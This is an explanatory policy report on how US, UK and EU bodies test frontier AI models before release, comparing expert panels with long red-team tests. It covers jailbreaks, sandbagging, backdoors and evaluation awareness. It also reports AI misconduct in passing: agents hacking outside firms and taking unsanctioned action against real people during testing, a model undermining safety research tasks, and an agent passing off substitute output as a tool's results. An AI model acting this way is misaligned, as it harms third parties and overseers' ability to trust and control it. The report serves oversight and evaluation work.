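# Expert panels and red-team tests in government evaluation of AI models before release

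## How governments examine AI models before release

Several governments now examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before developers release them. The official in charge may have only weeks before a launch to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people operating it. The government then decides, based on that assessment, whether to let the launch go ahead, ask for a delay, or press the developer to strengthen the model's protections first.

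Automated benchmarks provide the quickest evidence. A program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. Because every model faces the same tasks, officials can compare a new model with its predecessors. But a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include, and nobody follows up on odd answers.

An expert panel is a group of specialists who judge a model's risk using argument and evidence gathered by others, such as test results and documents. They might read benchmark scores and the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities and safety tests), question the developer's staff, and write an opinion. In a red-team test, people act as adversaries, often with automated tools, to find out what they can make the model do. A test that lasts weeks or more gives them time to adapt their methods and to retest after the developer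 has made fixes. A successful attack does not by itself establish how much danger the public faces.

### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

Testing what a model can do requires a different version of the model than testing its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Testers measuring ability need a version whose safeguards don't interfere. According to The Next Web, developers often give US government evaluators versions with reduced safeguards, so that the evaluators can look for knowledge of biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour that would be hard to control. Testers of safeguards need a model with exactly the protections it will have when the public uses it.

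Two models that the US company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 show why the distinction matters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A test of raw hacking ability would therefore produce much the same result for both. The case for releasing Fable 5 widely rested on its safeguards, especially its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block dangerous requests or answers.

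Jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, vary in seriousness. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. A report that testers "broke" a model is of little use to officials unless they know which kind of jailbreak the testers found.

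Ability tests have their own difficulty, elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting or further training. A model that fails a hacking task on a plain request may succeed once testers give it suitable software and many attempts. Weak elicitation leads to false negatives, where testers find no danger although one exists, and the score alone does not show how hard they tried.

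Test results also depend on how much access testers have and when they test. Black-box testers see only a model's outputs, whereas white-box testers can also examine and alter its internals. Because developers keep changing a model until late in its development, the checkpoint, or saved version, that a government tests may differ from the one the developer releases. An early checkpoint leaves more time for testing and repairs, but the results may not apply to the released model.

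### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and its unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

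The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers three days stays within the terms. Section 3 deals with cyber abilities and does not provide for testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or might resist its operators.

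The order requires the government to build and maintain the benchmark, but no clause obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified gaps the order could leave: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

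Officials finished the framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how it would report results. The White House then decided not to publish the framework and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), to share the details only with participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials had presented the final text at a meeting but had not let attendees scan or photograph it, which left even participating companies with little to refer to. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

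What the public knows of the contents comes mostly from unnamed sources. An August report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gave the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of the last two conditions.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside it.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
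- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This reduces the risk of testing a checkpoint that differs from the released model, but it leaves developers little time to fix any serious flaws evaluators find.

In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not disclose which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside specialists able to catch mistakes.

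A different body, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, handles unclassified testing. It was called CAISI until 2026, and its name changed because US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, where they used to write "AI". On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI thus covers the biological question that the classified benchmark leaves out. The page doesn't include loss of control over a model among its examples, although The Next Web lists autonomous behaviour among the things CAISSI's evaluators look for.

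OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the centre since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in 2026, shortly before the executive order. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public. In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

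### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the UK government. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed in 2025. Its staff study models' dangerous abilities and safeguards in areas including cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of human control. AISI is a research body rather than a regulator, and it sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. One of these models was Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The company did not say how many of those hours were AISI's.

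The European Union, by contrast, has written its powers into law. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is meeting its legal obligations, if the information the Office has already demanded is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

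These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Detailed rules on access and on the choice of experts followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules extended access to model weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour. This access would make white-box testing possible. A provider that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counted this sanction among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

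The Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before launching a model. The Commission can evaluate a model at any point after one of the two grounds arises, which may be well after release. Its first formal investigations look likely to concern past events. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The agents did this during the companies' own testing, so even a thorough check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

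### What can stop a release

Most of these arrangements give a government information and leave the decision to the developer.

| Arrangement | What officials examine | Must the developer take part? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led framework (US) | Cyber abilities, against a classified benchmark | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, in unclassified tests | No | No |
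| Export controls (US) | No set examination | Yes | Yes, in effect |
| AISI (UK) | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | No | No |
| AI Act (EU) | Legal compliance and systemic risks | Yes | No approval before launch, but the Commission can seek to restrict or withdraw a model |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and a provider that ignores the request faces a fine.

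The US government's power to stop a release lies outside the testing system. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

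The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a favorable result, says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

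OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration gave the go-ahead for the wider launch on 8 July. Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, argued in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such episodes make the framework voluntary in name only and flatly contradict the order's promise. But that promise, in section 3(c), only bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. It does not affect the Commerce Department's powers under export law. Conner's argument is stronger on incentives, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its newest model for nearly three weeks has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay.

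Both sides in the dispute over Fable 5 knew that someone had got past the model's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is, and thousands of hours of attacks before launch had not produced one. Opinion on how governments should examine the next model divides into three camps. Supporters of expert panels hold that specialists who weigh all the evidence can reach a sound judgement in the few weeks available, and can consider dangers that attacking the model would not reveal. Supporters of long red-team tests answer that nobody knows what a model can do, or whether its safeguards hold, until skilled adversaries have worked on it for weeks. Supporters of combining the methods want red teams to produce the evidence and a panel to decide what the teams should test and how far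 the government can rely on the results.

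## The case for expert panels

In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about how serious an attack on Fable 5 was, and another attack would not have settled the dispute. Supporters of expert panels think most release decisions are like this, because someone has to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and how much evidence is missing, and test results alone can't replace that judgment.

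Suppose testers report that a new model completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. To estimate the risk, an official also needs to know how many people might use the model for attacks, what they could already do with older tools, how much damage they could cause, and how quickly defenders could repair the software. Severity can also outweigh likelihood, so a 1 percent chance of an epidemic may justify a longer delay than a 50 percent chance of a few more website outages. And some evidence will be missing, because nobody had time to run a test or because the developer changed the model after testing.

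A government could instead set a threshold and hold back any model that scores above it. But whoever sets the threshold at 70 percent rather than 50 has to answer the same questions before seeing the model.

Tests are least conclusive about the risk of losing control over a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that researchers have yet to agree on a way to measure whether more powerful AI systems would work against human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra warned that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and did not conclude that officials should defer to specialists. A panel can address that concern only if outsiders can follow how its members reached their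 finding from the evidence.

### How a well-run panel works

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for collecting specialists' judgements in a form that others can check. (In AI evaluation, "elicitation" can also mean drawing out a model's abilities, which is unrelated.) One precursor is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. The more recent IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Either method could work for evaluating a model before release.

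The panel first needs a question that every member will read the same way. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. A better question would be "How likely is it that, within a year of general release, someone will use this model to carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in losses and that they could not have carried out without it?"

Choosing members is difficult because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or know people who do. Members therefore declare their jobs, shareholdings, research funding and personal ties, and the chair can bar someone from reviewing one developer's model but let them review another's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, described this difficulty at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models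 and reviews developers' safety claims. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

All members then receive the same evidence file. For a new model, it would include the benchmark scores, an account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the system card, a description of the safeguards, any red-team reports, records of past incidents, and a list of tests that nobody ran. If the developer cooperates, reviewers can see much more than the published documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic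 Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen of their questions.

Before any discussion, each member privately writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their reasons. If members discussed the question first, the most senior person or the first to speak would tend to pull the others towards their own figure.

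The chair circulates the estimates without names, and the panel discusses where they differ. The aim is to find out why one member's figure is, for example, ten times another's, and members do not have to agree. The two may have read the question differently, or one may know of a route to harm that the other has not considered. Members then make a second estimate, again in private, so that they can change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues.

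Finally, the panel pools the second estimates and writes up its finding. The write-up should give the pooled figure, the range, the main reasons, any missing evidence, and what new evidence would change the conclusion. Members who disagree write a dissent. An official who reads only the pooled figure would not learn, for example, that one specialist thought the risk many times higher and was the only panel member who had worked on the relevant kind of attack.

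### Why the pooling rule comes first

Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious harm at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent. The median, or middle value, is 5 percent, and the mean is 11.6 percent. A government that has said it will ask for a delay whenever the risk reaches 10 percent would let the launch go ahead if it used the median, but would ask for a delay if it used the mean.

There are good arguments for both the mean and the median. An official who thinks each of the five estimates is equally likely to be right should take the mean, because one fifth of each adds up to 11.6 percent. The mean also takes account of the expert at 40 percent, which matters if the harm would be very large. The median limits the influence of a careless or tactical member. If the expert at 40 percent wanted a delay and wrote 80 instead, the mean would rise to 19.6 percent, but the median would stay at 5.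 Other rules fall between the two. For example, statisticians sometimes take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a single high figure than the ordinary mean does and here comes to about 5.7 percent.

Discussion can change the median and the mean by different amounts. Suppose the expert who estimated 40 percent describes a route to harm that the others had overlooked, and the others persuade that expert that one of the safeguards would probably block it. The second estimates might be 3, 5, 8, 15 and 30 percent. The median would rise from 5 to 8 percent, a large change, but the mean would rise only from 11.6 to 12.2 percent.

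Officials who pick the rule after seeing the numbers can therefore pick the outcome, which would give a government under pressure to approve a popular product an easy way to do so. Before anyone writes a first estimate, the panel needs to publish its rule, any weighting of members by expertise, and what it will do when a member doesn't answer. Experts' numerical forecasts have a mixed record. Setting the rule in advance won't make them more accurate, but it stops anyone from choosing among them afterwards.

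### Three reviews from 2026

Three groups of specialists published reviews in 2026 that show what people can learn from documents and argument. These reviews resemble the reading and reporting stages of a panel more than the pooling of estimates.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, after the company rated it very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The rating rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of the threats that matter. Four arguments support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, but Anthropic says two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

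METR's reviewers examined this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

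The reviewers' reasons may be more useful to a government than their verdict. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the verdict may not hold for the next, more capable model, and an official who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) judged a different kind of evidence, mathematical results. On 16 November the AI company Anthropic gave several of the group's members its results on lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The results included a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems that underlie the US government's encryption standards. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later.

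The group's main finding was that the attack does not currently threaten the standards, because it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Members used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it requires. The attack is important because, when designers enlarge each component of such a system, the computation needed to break it grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The standards, however, keep the components at a fixed size and gain strength by adding more of them.

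CIRG also expected the attack to improve in the near future, and said the key question was whether the improvements would make the systems easier to break in practical use. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level their applications can support, and design systems that can switch encryption schemes quickly. It asked AI companies to report not only their successful attacks but also which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. The assessment presents a single collective view, with no individual estimates or dissents. A government could have better judged how fast it needed to act if CIRG had given a probability, with a range, that the attack would improve in the near future.

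The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, studied system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers wanted to know how much of the cards' content outsiders could verify, and did not evaluate the models themselves. The analysis came out within three weeks of the models' launch, while the US export controls had both offline.

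The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer publicly. They also found that some safety results had got worse. The card reports tests by Britain's AISI in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic had disclosed these declines, but under a reassuring headline, and the researchers called this the clearest case of the card presenting the model as better than the evidence shows.

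The researchers compared several companies' cards, which kept them from treating every fault as Anthropic's own. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about training data that contained test questions. Two problems appeared specific to Anthropic, which had stopped disclosing certain details about that training data and had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling the user.

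### What panels detect well

Experts who read a developer's safety argument closely can find faults that nobody would find by attacking the model. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research well before it could fully automate the work. Anthropic also relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the reviewers thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed, among other problems. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

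The reviewers still agreed with the conclusion. They said they would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone, but that it had since become more credible because of METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. This distinction is useful to officials because a model may well be safe even when the developer's case for its safety is poor, and the right response is then to ask for a better case.

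Panels can also question whether a good test result means what it appears to mean. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. It warned that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, could weaken the company's assessment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running the same test more often will not reveal the problem.

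Expert review is also useful for judging whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers promise to take extra precautions once a model's abilities reach a certain level, so it matters who decides when that has happened. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly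 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Specialists can also rule out implausible dangers. A report that AI has found a new attack on the government's encryption standards might alarm a minister, but cryptographers could explain that nobody could carry it out. A biologist might notice that a model's frightening answer helps only with the easy part of making a weapon. The same specialists can score the answers that a red team obtains.

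Some failures occur outside the public version of a model, and a panel can find them only in the company's records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon classifiers on chats with its contractors. A red team attacking the public version during those months would have found the classifiers working.

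### Official panels in Europe and California

The European Union has the most formal arrangement. The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on evaluation methods, the risks of general-purpose models, and which models the Act's stricter rules should cover. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, its members took up their posts on 1 June 2026, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU and its associated countries, with no more than three from any one country. The European Commission lists 60 members, most of them academics. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and their fields include cyber offence, misuse, risk assessment and methods of testing models' abilities.

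The European Commission's expert panel has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most private reviews. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members may not work for an AI model provider, as employees or under contract, during their term. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest alongside their biographies.

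The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and the Commission can respond by evaluating the model. The panel cannot restrict a model itself, but it can respond to events. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor what models do. The panel's sixty members are too many for the discussion that elicitation requires, so a few of them would presumably judge each model.

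California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked experts for advice on policy. He formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in autumn 2024, when he vetoed a prominent bill to regulate AI, and appointed a new expert group in September 2026. The earlier group published draft advice in March 2025. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) listed four proposals: that AI companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, that an independent third party evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state assess whether it needs a system for informing the government about harmful models. KALW reported that the state would require disclosure, but CalMatters reported that the group wanted lawmakers to encourage it.

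These proposals concern the evidence available to any later panel. Whistleblower protections, for example, would give a panel a way to learn about results that a developer had left out of its file.

### When the developer controls the evidence

Critics object that panels see only what the developer shows them. A red team can at least run its own tests, but a panel can't take a worrying internal result into account if it never learns of it. Supporters reply that a panel can demand specific evidence and report publicly what the developer refused to provide or to let it publish.

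METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to private information, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. The company removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers advance faster. But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had made a similar disclosure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It stated there that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

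A table of redactions shows outsiders where the gaps are, but they still have to take the reviewers' word for what the hidden evidence means, which is close to the opaque judgement that Cotra warned against. A government panel would have less of this problem, because Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from its competitors, and that is no reason to keep it from officials bound to secrecy.

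The right to report a refusal also has to be in the terms from the start. For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, but if a developer does use a veto, the reviewers have no published review in which to report it. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Gyges was unimpressed, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

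European law partly addresses that criticism. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work. A provider that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The US testing arrangements are voluntary, but an American panel could still ask for the same documents and tell officials which ones the developer withheld. The officials would then have to decide how much a refusal should count against the release.

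## The case for long red-team tests

A red team can produce evidence that does not depend on what the developer discloses. If testers get a model to give working help with a cyberattack, the developer can't claim that its safeguards would have blocked the request, though it may dispute how much the result matters, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. Anyone with the same access can check the result by repeating the test, without having to trust the developer or the testers.

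The first argument for long red-team tests is that a three-day test imitates only an attacker who gives up after three days. In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a product launched in July 2025 that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI concluded that anyone trying to cause biological harm with the model's help would have to keep probing it for weeks or months.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will get past a model's safeguards. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success, but a developer that notices a run of suspicious requests can lower it by banning the account.

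OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for persistent attackers by plotting some jailbreak results against the number of attempts allowed. With a budget of 50 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A single refusal rate is harder to interpret. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

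### Choosing the threat and the access

A long test begins with a description of the attacker the team will imitate, including that person's aims, skills, money and time. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists chose two attackers: a novice trying to make and use a known biological threat, and an expert trying to do the same with the model's direct help. They mapped the steps each attacker would have to complete, and marked a step as critical if the attacker could not skip it and a model could provide much of the help. Without such a map, a team can spend weeks extracting embarrassing answers that would not help an attacker.

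The team then negotiates its access. From May 2025, Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so AISI could probe the others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

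Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI pointed out that some of the same failures would be much harder for them to find. A jailbreak found with deep access therefore proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider would soon find it. The access saves testers time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that government testers received systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones.

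*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and assumes at least 20 working days of testing.

At level 1, testers have black-box access and basic information. They can query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training to refuse. They can also read the model's written reasoning, try earlier checkpoints and turn filters on or off. This is enough to find obvious jailbreaks and roughly estimate the model's abilities. The written reasoning can help them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But no team can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response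 to a particular trigger.

Level 2 adds what the researchers call grey-box access. Testers can train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed and so give a better estimate of its full capabilities. They can see how each filter responded to a request, which helps them find weak points. They can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A black-box team might sample thousands of answers and never see a particular dangerous answer that the model gives only once in 10,000 tries, whereas a team with these probabilities can directly calculate how likely that answer is. Charnock and colleagues cite the classifier access and safeguard details that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American testers as examples of this level.

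Level 3 gives testers white-box access and comprehensive information. They can inspect the filters directly and read full internal evaluation reports. They can also search the model's internals for harmful behaviour that never showed up in its answers, or for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried this on closed models, so the evidence for its value came from open ones.

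Some of that evidence is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's tests, describes detectors that researchers built to identify sandbagging from a small model's internal activity. These worked well at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that used only the model's output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy with a larger model and a more complex task.

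Developers worry that testers could leak their designs or help someone copy them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers a controlled interface. They also think companies can already offer level 2 access.

### From elicitation to retest

Before testing the safeguards, the team needs to know how capable the model is. Drawing out its full abilities, known as elicitation, can take weeks and greatly change the results. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model for cyber tasks, and the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25 percent success rate with only about 13 percent of the text processing the old one needed. An official who had seen only the first score would have underestimated how capable the model was and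 how cheaply someone could use it.

Strong elicitation is risky. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its test environment. A team that tries to elicit a model's full hacking ability has to build a secure environment first, which takes time.

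Testers send requests that the safeguards should block, study the results, and change their approach. OpenAI asked 16 experienced red-teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, to attack ChatGPT Agent before its launch. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided, after human review, that its policy allowed the content.

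An answer that looks alarming may not be dangerous, so the team has to check whether the harmful output would work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT Agent, gave it a task that required a biological design tool. The agent could not run the tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. A tester who had recorded the task as completed would have overstated the danger. Other specialists found that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

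Testers can more easily confirm that a cyberattack works, because they can run the code against a copy of the target. In biology they often have to rely on specialists who score the answers against a list of the points a working answer must contain. AISI scores models' laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, and has checked the scale by carrying out some of the instructions in a laboratory. Instructions that score below five lack at least one essential component. Testers should also put the same request to older models. Doing this before Fable 5 launched would have let officials check Anthropic's later defence of the model.

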